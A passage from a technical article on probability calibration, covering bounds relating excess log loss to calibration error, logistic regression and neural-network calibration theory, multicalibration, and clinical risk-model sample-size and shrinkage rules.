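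The chi-squared limit leaves open how many examples are enough for the approximation to hold. Chardon and colleagues answer this for well-specified logistic regression with independent Gaussian features of unit variance. Let B be the larger of e (about 2.72) and the length of the true coefficient vector. If n is at least a constant times B(d + t), then with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) the maximum-likelihood estimate exists and its excess log loss is at most a constant times (d + t)/n. If d is at least 70, t is at least 1, and n is below a smaller constant times B(d + t), the estimate fails to exist with probability at least e^(−t).

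The factor B appears because large coefficients make the labels more predictable. This makes a sample more likely to be separable, meaning that some linear rule classifies every training example correctly. In that case, the likelihood has no maximum. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it gives only the scaling of the required sample size, not a number. The theorem also depends on the distribution of the inputs. If we assume only that the inputs have light tails, the dependence on B can become exponential.

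### Deep networks and smooth probabilities

When a model has at least as many parameters as examples, √(d/(4n)) is 0.5 or more, which is too large to be useful, and the classical result behind it no longer applies anyway. Another approach is to assume that f∗ is smooth and ask how well a network can learn it. Zhang and colleagues did this for fully connected networks trained on log loss. They describe the problem by the number of input variables D and the smoothness s. At s = 1 the slope of f∗ is limited, and at s = 2 the slope itself changes at a limited rate. The excess log loss is then of order

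n^(−s / (s + D))

up to powers of log n.

We can roughly explain the exponent by dividing the input space into cells of width h and estimating one probability in each. There are on the order of h^(−D) cells, so by the classical result noise adds excess loss of order h^(−D)/n. Within a cell, the smoothness of f∗ limits the approximation error to order h^s. Where the true probability is 0, the excess loss is proportional to this error, not its square. For example, predicting 0.01 when the true probability is 0 adds 0.01 to the expected log loss, whereas predicting 0.51 when it is 0.5 adds only 0.0002. Setting h^s equal to h^(−D)/n gives the rate above.

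For s = 2 and D = 10, the excess falls as n^(−1/6) and the bound on CE falls as n^(−1/12). Halving the bound therefore takes 2¹², or 4,096, times as much data. The rates are much better under stronger assumptions:

| Assumption | Excess log loss | Bound on CE | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-specified, fixed d | n^(−1) | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Smooth f∗, s = 2, D = 10 | n^(−1/6) | n^(−1/12) | 4,096 times |
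| Smooth and bounded log-odds, s = 2, D = 10 | n^(−2/7) | n^(−1/7) | 128 times |
| f∗ built from smooth functions of two variables, s = 2 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |

The third row requires that the true probabilities not be close to 0 or 1, so that the excess loss is proportional to the squared error. Zhang and colleagues consider this unrealistic for image recognition, and cite networks whose estimated probabilities on CIFAR-10 are almost all near 0 or 1. But this is weak evidence about the true probabilities, because an over-confident network would produce such estimates even if the true probabilities were less extreme.

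If f∗ is a composition of simple steps, each of which uses only a few variables or takes a maximum, the rate does not depend on D (last row). For example, an image contains a cat if at least one of its parts does, so the probability for the whole image can be a maximum over its parts. This structure may explain why networks can learn from images with thousands of input values, but nobody can observe f∗ to check for it.

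These theorems assume that training finds the exact minimum of the training loss within a class of sparse networks whose size grows with n at a prescribed rate, so they do not describe how large networks are usually trained. In the second row, the number of nonzero weights grows roughly as n^(5/6), which is eventually far below the number of examples.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the rate n^(−s/(s + D)) for all such f∗, apart from logarithmic factors. This holds even if no true probability is near 0.5, so that one class is always clearly more likely. The rate limits how fast excess log loss can fall, but CE can fall much faster. For example, a model that predicts the event's overall frequency in the training data for every input has a CE of order 1/√n, regardless of the number of input variables. Excess log loss falls slowly because it is difficult to tell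 inputs apart, which is a matter of refinement.

### Small calibration error with a large loss

A low CE does not imply a low excess log loss, because CE ignores refinement loss. In the earlier two-input example, the model that predicts 0.5 for both inputs is perfectly calibrated, but it has a log loss of 0.693, all of which is refinement loss. Liu and colleagues note that a model can similarly achieve group calibration by predicting each group's average, and they call such a predictor "pathological".

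The calibration part alone can also be large when CE is small. Suppose a model is exactly right except on one input in a thousand, where it predicts a probability of 10⁻⁹ for an event whose true probability is 0.5. These inputs add 0.0005 to CE but 0.0097 to the log loss, so the bound on CE is 0.07. If the model predicted exactly 0 for them, CE would hardly change, but the expected log loss would be infinite.

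If every prediction lies between ε and 1 − ε, a reverse bound also holds, and the calibration part is at most CE/(ε(1 − ε)). No restriction of this kind bounds the refinement loss, because a model that always predicts 0.5 satisfies all of them.

### The unknown loss of f∗

To apply the bound to a trained model, we need its excess log loss. A test set gives an estimate of the model's own loss, but the loss of f∗ is usually unknown. Liu and colleagues note that experimental data cannot in general determine the difference between the two. If a model has a log loss of 0.30 and f∗ has a loss of 0.29, CE is at most about 0.07. If the input fully determines the label, f∗ has a loss of zero and the bound rises to about 0.39.

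Since the loss of f∗ is never negative, √(log loss / 2) is always a valid upper bound on CE, but it is useful only when the log loss is small. For example, a log loss of 0.02 guarantees a CE of at most 0.10. Finding a better model doesn't tighten the bound, because the difference between the two losses is only a lower limit on the excess.

We can estimate the calibration part without knowing f∗ by measuring how much recalibration lowers the loss. *Rethinking Early Stopping* does this with temperature scaling, which multiplies all the logits by one number chosen to minimise the loss on held-out data. This misses any miscalibration that a uniform rescaling cannot correct. Apart from sampling noise, the measured reduction is therefore a lower bound on the calibration part, so substituting it for E KL(c, f) in √(E KL(c, f) / 2) may not give an upper bound on CE.

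## Why the log-loss minimiser can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data

Unlimited data can reduce the excess log loss to zero only if the model class contains f∗ or can approximate it arbitrarily well. Otherwise the excess levels off at the approximation error, and so does the bound on CE. To isolate this effect, suppose that training has no sampling noise or optimisation error, so it finds the model with the lowest expected log loss in its class. This model satisfies several useful conditions, but it may still be miscalibrated.

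### What logistic regression guarantees

In logistic regression, the logit is z = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Written in terms of the logit, the log loss on an example is ln(1 + e^z) − Yz, and its slope in z is f(X) − Y. A small change in w_j moves z by x_j times as much, so the slope of the expected loss in w_j is E[(f(X) − Y) x_j]. At the minimum all these slopes are zero, which gives

E[Y − f(X)] = 0 and E[(Y − f(X)) x_j] = 0 for every feature j

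The left condition comes from the intercept b and means that the average prediction equals the overall frequency of the event. If x_j is 1 for women and 0 for men, its condition means that the average prediction among women also equals the event's frequency among women. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, call a model multiaccurate if its residual Y − f(X) is nearly uncorrelated with every function in a chosen collection. They prove that logistic regression remains multiaccurate with a penalty of α times the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty can offset a slope of at most α, so no feature's average product with the residual exceeds α.

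Calibration requires the residuals to average to zero among inputs that receive the same prediction. Equivalently, E[(Y − f(X)) h(f(X))] = 0 for every bounded function h. The conditions above cover only linear functions of the features. The logit is one such function, so multiplying all the logits by a constant, or adding a constant to them, cannot lower the expected loss. Temperature scaling therefore leaves a population-optimal logistic regression unchanged, even if its CE is large.

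The conditions do imply calibration in some cases. If the features are indicators that divide the inputs into separate groups, the model makes one prediction per group, and that prediction must equal the group's event frequency. A decision tree that predicts the event frequency in each leaf is calibrated for the same reason.

Scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* has softened its claim that logistic regression is calibrated because it optimises log loss. The current edition describes logistic regression only as "more likely" to be well calibrated, and notes that the data in its illustration come from a linear mechanism, which makes the model well-specified.

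### Two overlapping classes

In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok and colleagues give a simple example in which logistic regression fails. There is one feature x, and the two classes are equally common. In class 0, x is uniform between −3 and 1, and in class 1 it is uniform between −1 and 3. The true probability therefore takes only three values, while the logistic curve rises smoothly:

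| Range of x | Share of inputs | True probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1 | 25% | 0 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| −1 to 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 1 | 0.81 to 0.99 |

By symmetry the best intercept is zero, and solving E[(Y − f(X)) X] = 0 numerically gives a slope of about 1.45. Between x = 0 and x = 1 the predictions are too high, which contributes −0.027 to this expectation. Between x = 1 and x = 3 they are too low, which contributes +0.027. These contributions cancel, but the calibration error is not zero because the errors occur at different predicted probabilities.

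Just below x = 1, the model predicts 0.81 for an event that happens half the time. Because the prediction rises with x, each predicted value occurs at only one x, so CE is the average distance between f and f∗. This distance averages 0.167 over the middle half of the inputs and 0.069 over the outer half, so CE is about 0.118.

No two inputs share a prediction, so the refinement loss is zero and the entire excess log loss of 0.078 is calibration loss. The general bound therefore limits CE to at most 0.20. The model class also contains a perfectly calibrated model, which predicts 0.5 for every input, but minimising log loss selects the miscalibrated model because its log loss is lower (0.424 versus 0.693).

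The smooth calibration error (smCE) of the fitted model is only about 0.012, a tenth of its CE. The error changes sign at predictions of 0.19, 0.5 and 0.81, and a function h of limited slope cannot match these changes closely. The best h never exceeds about 0.25 in absolute value. A model can therefore have a low smCE and still make large errors at particular predictions, such as predicting 0.81 when the true probability is 0.5.

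### Calibration and the gain from post-processing

The split of the excess loss implies that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its predictions can lower the expected log loss. In the example, applying a step function with values 0, 0.5 and 1 to the predictions would lower the loss by the full 0.078.

Requiring that no function at all can help is a strong demand, since neural networks do not easily represent sudden jumps. Błasiok and colleagues therefore consider only gradual corrections and relate the possible saving to smCE. They begin with squared loss. A correction replaces each prediction f with f + η(f), where η has slope at most 1 in either direction and the result stays between 0 and 1. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected squared loss that such a correction can achieve. For every model and every distribution,

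smCE² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 smCE

The proof expands the square:

E(Y − f − η)² = E(Y − f)² − 2E[(Y − f)η] + E[η²]

The correction therefore reduces the loss by 2E[(Y − f)η] − E[η²]. Since η is one of the functions h allowed in the definition of smCE, the reduction is at most 2 smCE, which proves the upper bound.

For the lower bound, let s be the smCE and let h be the function that attains it, so that E[(Y − f)h(f)] = s. The correction η = s·h reduces the loss by 2s² − s²E[h²], which is at least s² because h lies between −1 and 1. If a corrected prediction falls outside [0, 1], moving it to the nearest endpoint brings it closer to both possible labels and can only reduce the loss further.

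Simple cases show that neither constant can be improved. If a model predicts 0.55 for a fair coin, its smCE is 0.05 and its gap is 0.0025, which is exactly the square of the smCE. The upper bound is almost exact for the earlier pair of inputs whose labels are certain and whose predictions are 0.499 and 0.501. Their smCE is 0.000499 and their gap is 0.000997, because a correction of limited slope can double the distance between the predictions.

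The theorem makes no assumption about how close f is to f∗, so it also covers models with a large excess loss.

### Why log loss needs logits

The same definition fails for log loss. Błasiok and colleagues take two equally common inputs with true probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and a model that predicts ε and 1 − ε. As ε approaches zero, smCE approaches 0.05, but the log loss grows without limit, because 10% of the time each input has the label to which the model assigns probability ε. A small correction to the probabilities removes nearly all of this loss, so the gap also grows without limit, and no constant multiple of smCE can bound it.

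Correcting the logits avoids the problem. The correction replaces each logit z with z + η(z), where η has slope at most 1 and lies between −4 and 4. In the example with ε, moving each logit by at most 4 can reduce the log loss by no more than 0.4, however extreme the predictions are. This correction is also natural for neural networks, since developers usually add layers before the final sigmoid.

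The matching calibration measure is the dual smCE, the largest average of h(z)(Y − f(X)) over functions h of the logit with values in [−1, 1] and slope at most 1/4. The theorem for log loss is

2 (dual smCE)² ≤ logit post-processing gap ≤ 4 dual smCE

The constants come from the curvature of the log loss as a function of the logit, which is p(1 − p) and never exceeds 1/4. Moving a logit by η therefore lowers the loss by at least (Y − f)η − η²/8. Let s now be the dual smCE and h the function that attains it, and choose η = 4s·h. The average reduction is then at least 4s² − 2s² = 2s². For the upper bound, the loss is convex in the logit, so moving it by η lowers the loss by at most (Y − f)η. Dividing η by 4 gives an allowed function, so the average reduction is at most 4s.

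The ordinary smCE is never larger than the dual version. The sigmoid has slope at most 1/4, so a function with slope 1 in the probability has slope at most 1/4 in the logit. A small logit gap therefore guarantees a small smCE:

smCE ≤ √(logit post-processing gap / 2)

For the overlapping classes, the dual smCE is about 0.018 and the logit gap is about 0.042. The best correction sets the logit to zero wherever it was between about −0.9 and 0.9, and doubles its rate of change outside that range. This removes more than half of the excess log loss. The bound then limits smCE to 0.145, about twelve times the actual value, so the theorem can be loose even though its constants are the best possible.

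### Model classes that can absorb the correction

Logistic regression is miscalibrated in the example because its model class does not contain the corrected model. The corrected model's logit is flat and then steep, while logistic regression allows only a straight line. If a class contains the corrected version of each of its models, a population minimiser has a gap of zero and is perfectly calibrated.

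In practice, larger models cost more, and developers limit their complexity. Structural risk minimisation expresses this as a penalty. It minimises the expected loss plus λ·μ(f), where μ(f) measures complexity, for instance as the number of layers. Błasiok and colleagues prove that if every correction keeps the model in the class and adds at most one unit to μ, the minimiser for squared loss satisfies

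smCE ≤ √λ

A correction adds a penalty of at most λ, so if one lowered the loss by more than λ, the corrected model would have a lower penalised loss and the original would not be the minimiser. The gap is therefore at most λ, and by the theorem on squared loss, smCE is at most √λ. For example, when λ = 0.0001, smCE is at most 0.01. For log loss, the same argument with corrections to the logits gives a bound of √(λ/2).

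They also analyse a procedure that resembles how people develop networks. It finds the model with the lowest squared loss at a given size, then does the same at a size large enough to add one correction. If the larger model's loss is lower by more than α, the procedure moves to that size and repeats. The loss is between 0 and 1 and falls by more than α each time, so the procedure stops after at most 1/α increases. The final model has an smCE of at most √α. Setting α to 0.01, for example, guarantees an smCE of at most 0.1 after at most 100 increases.

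The requirement that the class contain its own corrections is restrictive. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, examine it for kernel methods, which build a prediction from similarities between inputs. The requirement holds for the Laplace kernel, a common similarity function, when there is a single input variable. It fails for the Laplace kernel with several variables and for the Gaussian kernel with any number. Both kernels can approximate any continuous function, so flexibility alone is not enough to meet the requirement. Fujisawa and Futami still obtain weaker guarantees for the cases where it fails, along with finite-sample bounds.

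### Do deep networks meet the condition?

A deep network can represent a gradual correction to its own predictions with a few extra layers, so the class of deep networks comes much closer than logistic regression to containing its own corrections. Błasiok and colleagues give three informal reasons why trained networks might have a small gap, but none is a proof.

Developers often choose between networks by accuracy, so even the developers of a state-of-the-art network may have left out a layer that would noticeably lower its test loss. Temperature scaling changes no decisions, so a network could need a large temperature correction without losing any accuracy.

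Another relies on a conjecture about stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. Many theorists suspect that SGD implicitly favours simple functions, as if it were minimising the loss plus a complexity penalty. If so, and if corrections add little to the penalty, the result on structural risk minimisation would apply. But nobody has identified the penalty, and corrections can add a lot to some plausible ones. For example, doubling the weights of the last layer doubles the logits, which is an allowed correction if they lie between −4 and 4. Under a penalty on squared weights, this quadruples the last layer's contribution, so the increase has no fixed limit.

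The remaining argument is that SGD may easily be able to correct a deep network's output, so it would have done so by the end of training if that lowered the loss. Błasiok and colleagues call this speculative. A proof would have to specify the architecture, the training schedule and the kind of data, and there is not even a precise definition of "natural" data.

All three arguments also concern the loss on the population, while SGD usually reduces the loss on a training set. Platt scaling, which multiplies a logit by one constant and adds another, greatly reduced the calibration error of the CIFAR-100 networks that Lee and colleagues tested. A large network can easily represent such a simple correction, so training probably missed it because it lowered the loss on new data but not on the training data. This difference between the two losses also matters when comparing older and newer image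 classifiers. Błasiok and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that training minimises the population loss for language models that see most of their training text only once.

Similar arguments have since appeared for language models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends to whole generated sequences the result that a model is calibrated exactly when no correction would reduce its loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) considers a one-parameter correction that rescales all probabilities above a threshold. If the model class can represent this rescaling, it cannot reduce the loss at a local minimum. This rules out one kind of miscalibration at that threshold, but the model may still be miscalibrated in other ways.

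### Calibration on many subgroups at once

Multicalibration extends calibration within groups to many groups at once, including groups that depend on the prediction, such as men over 60 with a predicted risk near 0.3. Formally, it requires

| E[ c(X, f(X)) (Y − f(X)) ] | ≤ γ

for every function c in a chosen collection, with values in [−1, 1]. If c is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, and the group makes up a share π of the population, the average residual in the group is at most γ/π. Multiaccuracy is weaker, because there c may depend on the input but not on the prediction.

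Logistic regression on a given set of features achieves only multiaccuracy. Recalibrating its output can undo the multiaccuracy, so Gopalan and colleagues alternate between fitting and recalibration until the model is approximately multiaccurate and calibrated. Each step lowers the squared distance to f∗, so the process must end. They also prove that no single increasing function of a weighted sum of features can satisfy both conditions in general, so recalibrating a logistic regression once with an increasing function cannot always achieve both.

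Large neural networks can achieve full multicalibration by loss minimisation alone, as Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, prove. Let the functions c be all those that a network with k nodes can compute. For any α > 0, and for all but at most (k + 2)/α network sizes n, every n-node network whose expected squared loss is within ε of the lowest possible for its size satisfies the multicalibration condition with

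γ = √(α + ε)

Unlike the group-calibration bound of Liu and colleagues, this result does not require the network's loss to be close to that of f∗. The proof has three steps:

- Suppose that the average of c(X, f(X))(Y − f(X)) is β for some function c. Adding β·c(x, f(x)) to the prediction lowers the squared loss by at least β², by the same calculation as for the post-processing gap.
- The corrected predictor is itself a network. It needs the original n nodes, another k nodes to compute c, and 2 nodes to keep the output between 0 and 1.
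- The lowest achievable loss never rises with network size and always lies between 0 and 1. It can therefore fall by more than α between sizes n and n + k + 2 for at most (k + 2)/α values of n. At every other size, β² is at most α + ε.

For k = 100, γ = 0.1 and exact minimisation, there are at most 10,200 exceptional network sizes, about 1% of the sizes up to a million. But γ = 0.1 guarantees nothing for a group with 5% of the population, because the bound on its average residual, γ/π, is 2, and residuals can't exceed 1. Lowering γ to 0.01 reduces the bound to 0.2 but allows up to 1.02 million exceptional sizes. For small groups, the guarantee is therefore informative only for very large networks.

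Adding a penalty of α/(k + 2) per node to the squared loss removes the exceptional sizes. Minimising this penalised loss gives a multicalibrated network with at most (k + 2)/α nodes, by the same reasoning as for structural risk minimisation. The results also hold for log loss if the corrections apply to logits.

Błasiok and colleagues show that, without such a penalty, a proof based only on combining models cannot do much better. In their example, each model reads a limited number of the m inputs, each input is +1 or −1, and the label is the majority vote of all m. If a model ignores k inputs, the product of the residual and the majority vote of those k still averages more than √(k/m)/π. With a suitable m, the number of model sizes that fail even multiaccuracy is of order k/α, the same order as the upper limit. A better result for neural networks would have to use some other property of the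 networks.

Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that minimising loss automatically produces fairness. Their theorem assumes near-minimal population loss and does not cover SGD or the number of training examples. Its guarantee also covers only groups that a small network can identify from the input, so it may miss a group defined by an attribute that the data do not record. Most multicalibration methods still use additional validation data to correct a trained model, according to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026).

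## The calibration slope and sample-size rules for risk models

Even when the model class contains f∗, a fitted model can be over-confident because it learned from limited data. Medical statisticians studied this effect in logistic regression decades before deep learning. Their models predict risks, such as death after heart surgery, from perhaps 5 to 30 patient characteristics, and are often fitted to only a few hundred or a few thousand patients. The statisticians summarise over-confidence in one number, the calibration slope, and use it to decide how many patients a study needs.

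### The calibration slope

To measure the slope, we take a fitted model, compute its logit z for each patient in a new sample from the same population, and run a logistic regression of the new outcomes on z alone:

log-odds of the event = a + s·z

The coefficient s is the calibration slope. A perfectly calibrated model has s = 1 and a = 0. If s is below 1, the logits are too spread out, so the model overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones. In *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance* (2020), Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues cite a 1958 paper by Cox for this use of the slope.

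A slope of 0.9 is a fairly mild error. If a = 0 and the straight line describes the new outcomes exactly, events given a predicted probability of 90% happen 87.8% of the time, and the gap between predicted and actual probability is never more than 2.4 percentage points. With a slope of 0.8, the largest gap is 5.0 points.

The slope misses errors that a linear adjustment of the logits cannot correct. In the earlier example of two overlapping classes, the best logistic regression has a CE of 0.118, but its slope is exactly 1 because rescaling its logits cannot lower the expected loss. The slope is therefore a poor check for misspecification, though it is a good measure of over-confidence caused by limited data.

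### Why maximum likelihood gives a slope below 1

The fitted weights partly reflect noise in the training labels, which does not carry over to new outcomes. The difference between two fitted logits is therefore usually larger than the difference between the true log-odds.

To estimate by how much, suppose the model is well-specified and has d weights besides the intercept. Rescale the parameters as before, so that each fitted weight has a variance of about 1/n around its true value. If the squares of the true weights add up to A, the squares of the fitted weights add up to about A + d/n. The multiplier that brings the fitted weights closest to the true ones is then about

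s ≈ A / (A + d/n)

The calibration slope is below 1 even if each fitted weight is correct on average. In small samples, maximum likelihood also tends to exaggerate the weights, as Van Calster and colleagues note, which lowers the slope further.

We don't know A, but we can estimate the slope from the likelihood-ratio statistic χ², which is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the fitted model and a model with only an intercept. It is roughly n times the sum of the squared fitted weights, so its average is about nA + d. Substituting this into the formula for s gives

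S = 1 − d/χ²

Van Houwelingen and Le Cessie published this "heuristic" shrinkage factor in 1990. Medical papers usually write p instead of d. Noise alone adds about 1 to χ² for each weight. If a model with 20 predictors has a χ² of 200, noise accounts for about 20 of it, and S is 0.9. If none of the 20 predictors is related to the outcome, χ² is about 20 and S is correctly about 0.

The formula is closely related to results in Copas (1983). Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, note that the predictor count in Copas's estimate for linear regression differs by 2, and that this adjustment has no formal justification for logistic regression.

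The shrinkage factor S can also be expressed in terms of log loss. Estimating d weights leads to an expected excess log loss of about d/(2n), and the predictors lower the training log loss by χ²/(2n). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives 1 − S, so over-confidence is severe when the loss from estimating the weights is large compared with the improvement the predictors seem to provide.

Hospital data show the same dependence on n and d. Pate, Martin and Riley (2026), in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*, used the records of 20,413 intensive-care patients, 17% of whom developed acute kidney injury. They repeatedly drew small samples, fitted a logistic regression to each, and measured its slope on the full data set. The average slopes were:

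| Patients in the sample | 10 predictors | 20 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 250 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

With 1,000 patients and 10 predictors, the slope falls short of 1 by 0.13. Doubling the number of predictors increases the shortfall to 0.24, and halving the number of patients increases it to 0.25. The shortfall is thus roughly proportional to d/n while it is small, which agrees with the theorem of Bai and colleagues. Exact theory also covers larger values of d/n.

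The extra predictors contributed little here. Medical papers use the c-statistic to measure how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a patient who has the event gets a higher predicted risk than one who doesn't, and it is 0.5 for random guesses and 1 for perfect ranking. When fitted to all the patients, the model with 10 predictors had a c-statistic of 0.69 and the one with 20 had 0.70.

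### The sample-size rule

Planning a study requires an estimate of S before there are any data, and therefore an estimate of χ². Riley and colleagues obtain one from the Cox–Snell R², a measure of how much the predictors explain:

R² = 1 − exp(−χ²/n)

Rearranging gives χ² = −n ln(1 − R²). But the R² in the training data is too high, because χ² includes noise. Researchers can more easily anticipate the R² in new patients, for instance from earlier models of the same disease, and this is about S times the training value. Using R² for the value in new patients and solving for n gives

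n = d / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S))

For 20 predictors, a target S of 0.9 and an anticipated R² of 0.1, ln(1 − 0.1/0.9) is −0.1178, so n = 20/(0.1 × 0.1178), or about 1,700 patients (Riley and colleagues give 1,698). The expected excess log loss at this size is 0.0059, so the general bound limits CE to 0.054. This limit is more than twice the largest gap that a slope of 0.9 produces when a = 0.

Riley and colleagues recommend an S of at least 0.9. They also require a small difference between the model's explanatory power in training data and in new patients, and a precise estimate of the overall risk. Each requirement gives a minimum sample size, and the study needs the largest of the three.

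The rule was meant to replace an older convention of at least 10 events per predictor. In the example, 1,698 patients provide 8.5 events per predictor if 10% of them have the event, and 25.5 if 30% do. The same R² represents a weaker model when the event is more common, because the highest possible R² is then larger (0.48 at 10%, 0.71 at 30%). No fixed number of events per predictor can therefore guarantee a given slope.

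*Development and internal–external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026), a study of coronary artery disease with 2,067 participants, used the formula with 32 parameters, an R² of 0.15 and an S of 0.9, and obtained a minimum of 1,756 participants. But the formula's derivation assumes regression fitted by maximum likelihood. In *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025) warn that the formula does not apply directly to methods such as random forests, which may need far more data.

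### Where the rule underestimates the data needed

Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models*, tested the formula on simulated patients, whose true risks are known. Their main simulation used 12 predictors, of which five affected the outcome and seven were noise. They combined six c-statistics, from 0.65 to 0.90, with event frequencies of 10%, 30% and 50%. For each combination, they generated 2,000 training sets of the size the formula recommends for S = 0.9 and measured each model's calibration slope on 100,000 new patients.

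The average calibration slope was close to 0.9 for weak models, but it was 0.82 or less at a c-statistic of 0.90. Reaching an average of 0.9 took at least 20% more patients than the formula gives at a c-statistic of 0.80, 50% more at 0.85, and 100% more at 0.90. A worked example from the formula's software has 24 predictors, an event frequency of 17.4% and a c-statistic of 0.89. The formula gives 620 patients for this example, but at that size the average slope was 0.80, and 52% of the models had a slope below 0.8. The study would need 1,310 patients to reach an average slope of 0.9.

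The formula fails for strong models because of an approximation that Copas had already identified. A patient with fitted probability p contributes information about the weights in proportion to p(1 − p), and the formula is accurate only if this factor varies little between patients. Strong models produce many probabilities near 0 and 1, where the factor is small. The formula then overestimates the slope, so the sample size it gives is too small.

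Pate and colleagues repeated the test with about 12,000 randomly generated combinations of predictors, weights and event frequencies. The formula again gave too few patients for strong models, but it gave too many for weak ones. They compared it with a method that Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues had proposed, which simulates training sets of different sizes until the average slope reaches the target. Under the formula, the average slope missed 0.9 by a mean of 0.041, and under the simulation method by 0.004. For an event with a frequency of 5%, such as pre-eclampsia in pregnancy, the two methods give these sample sizes:

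| Predictors | c-statistic | Formula | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 3,236 | 2,280 |
| 13 | 0.71 | 4,114 | 3,820 |
| 23 | 0.85 | 2,157 | 2,985 |

Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues consider the formula adequate below a c-statistic of 0.8, but Pate and colleagues found that it began to recommend too few patients at about 0.73. They caution that this threshold probably depends on how they generated the data. Riley, who led the work on the original formula, co-authored the 2026 study, which recommends replacing the formula with the simulation method and keeping the other two requirements from 2019.

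Those who prefer a formula can use Pavlou, Omar and Ambler's correction and enter a lower c-statistic than expected. With 10 predictors and an event frequency of 10%, the correction lowers a c-statistic of 0.85 to 0.804, which raises the calculated sample size by 42%. This brings the slope much closer to 0.9, although the sample is still slightly too small at a c-statistic of 0.90.

### Variation between samples

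A study can get a slope far from 0.9 even when its sample size gives a slope of 0.9 on average. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler therefore propose choosing n so that the slope has an 80% probability of falling between 0.85 and 1.15. They simulated models with a c-statistic of 0.7 and an event frequency of 10%, at sample sizes that gave a median slope of 0.9. The probability of a slope in this range was only 54% with 4 predictors, and 73% with 12. Raising it to 80% took 2.7 times as many patients with 4 predictors, but almost no extra patients with 18 or more predictors.

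Small models fare worse because the usual target, an average slope of 0.9, requires fewer patients when there are fewer weights. The slope then varies more from one sample to the next, which a rule based only on d/n doesn't account for. Even with 10 predictors and the 2,460 patients that the new target requires, an approximate variance formula gives the slope a standard deviation of about 0.09 around an average of 0.92.

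They also tested both targets on the records of 16,679 heart-valve patients, 7% of whom died in hospital. For a model with 11 predictors, the usual target required 2,250 patients and the new one 2,740. In 200 samples drawn from the records, the median slope and the probability of an acceptable slope were close to their targets, even though the calculation assumed normally distributed predictors and some of the real ones were binary.

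### Shrinking the fitted weights

If the fitted weights are too large by a predictable factor, we can multiply them by S and re-estimate the intercept so that the average prediction still matches the event frequency. This resembles temperature scaling, except that S comes from the training data, so no patients have to be held out. For example, Riley and colleagues describe a model of one-year mortality among 394 dialysis patients with diabetes. Its developers multiplied every weight by 0.903.

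Those developers estimated the factor by bootstrapping, which involves drawing samples with replacement from the training set, fitting a model to each, measuring each model's slope on the original training set, and averaging the slopes. Across about 14,000 simulated settings, Pate and colleagues found a mean error of 0.024 in the average bootstrap factor, compared with 0.077 for the heuristic factor, 1 − d/χ², and they recommend the bootstrap. In their hospital data, however, the average heuristic factor was closer to the slope in the full data set than the average bootstrap factor was in six of the eight combinations of sample size and number of predictors. The c-statistics there were about 0.7, where the heuristic formula works comparatively well.

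A shrinkage factor that is right on average can still be wrong for a particular training set. Van Calster and colleagues compared maximum likelihood with seven shrinkage methods in 60 simulated scenarios, with 1,000 training sets in each. The methods included the uniform shrinkage described above, as well as ridge and lasso regression, which penalise large weights during fitting. Shrinkage brought the slope closer to 1 on average, but in most scenarios it also made the slope vary more between training sets.

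Their measure of total error, the root mean square of ln s, combines the average error with this variation. In a scenario with five predictors and equally common outcomes, it was 0.38 for maximum likelihood with 100 patients and between 0.28 and 0.35 for the shrinkage methods. With 30 patients, the smallest sample size, it was 1.25 for maximum likelihood and ranged from 0.94 to 4.05 for the shrinkage methods, so some of them had much larger errors than maximum likelihood.

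Most of the methods also tended to shrink the weights least when the model needed the most shrinkage. The formula S = 1 − d/χ² shows how this can happen. If chance makes the predictors look unusually strong in the training set, the fitted weights are too large and need more shrinkage. But χ² is then also large, which brings S closer to 1, so the weights are shrunk less. The exception was Firth's correction, which modifies the likelihood to remove most of the small-sample bias in the weights. It reduced the variation and tended to shrink more when more was needed, but only by a small amount.

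*Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models* (2021) found that penalties estimated from the data become more uncertain as the sample gets smaller. *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning* (2024) found that standard ridge and lasso shrink coefficients too much in small samples, and that better ways of choosing the penalty bring the slope closer to 1 and make it less variable.

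Shrinkage is therefore a poor substitute for more data. In the simulations of Pavlou, Omar and Ambler, it raised the probability of an acceptable slope only from 60% to 65% for a model with 6 predictors at the usual sample size. It helped more in larger models. With 10 predictors, it reduced the sample needed for an 80% probability from 2,460 patients to about 2,000. Pavlou and colleagues recommend calculating the sample size for plain maximum likelihood, then applying shrinkage unless there are very few predictors.

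## Exact results for logistic regression with many features

The shrinkage formulas for medical risk models are approximations, and they fail for strong models. For a well-specified logistic regression with many Gaussian features, statisticians can calculate the over-confidence almost exactly at every predicted probability. The calculation shows why the calibration error is proportional to d/n when that ratio is small, even though the general bound from excess log loss falls only as √(d/n).

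### Letting the number of features grow with the data

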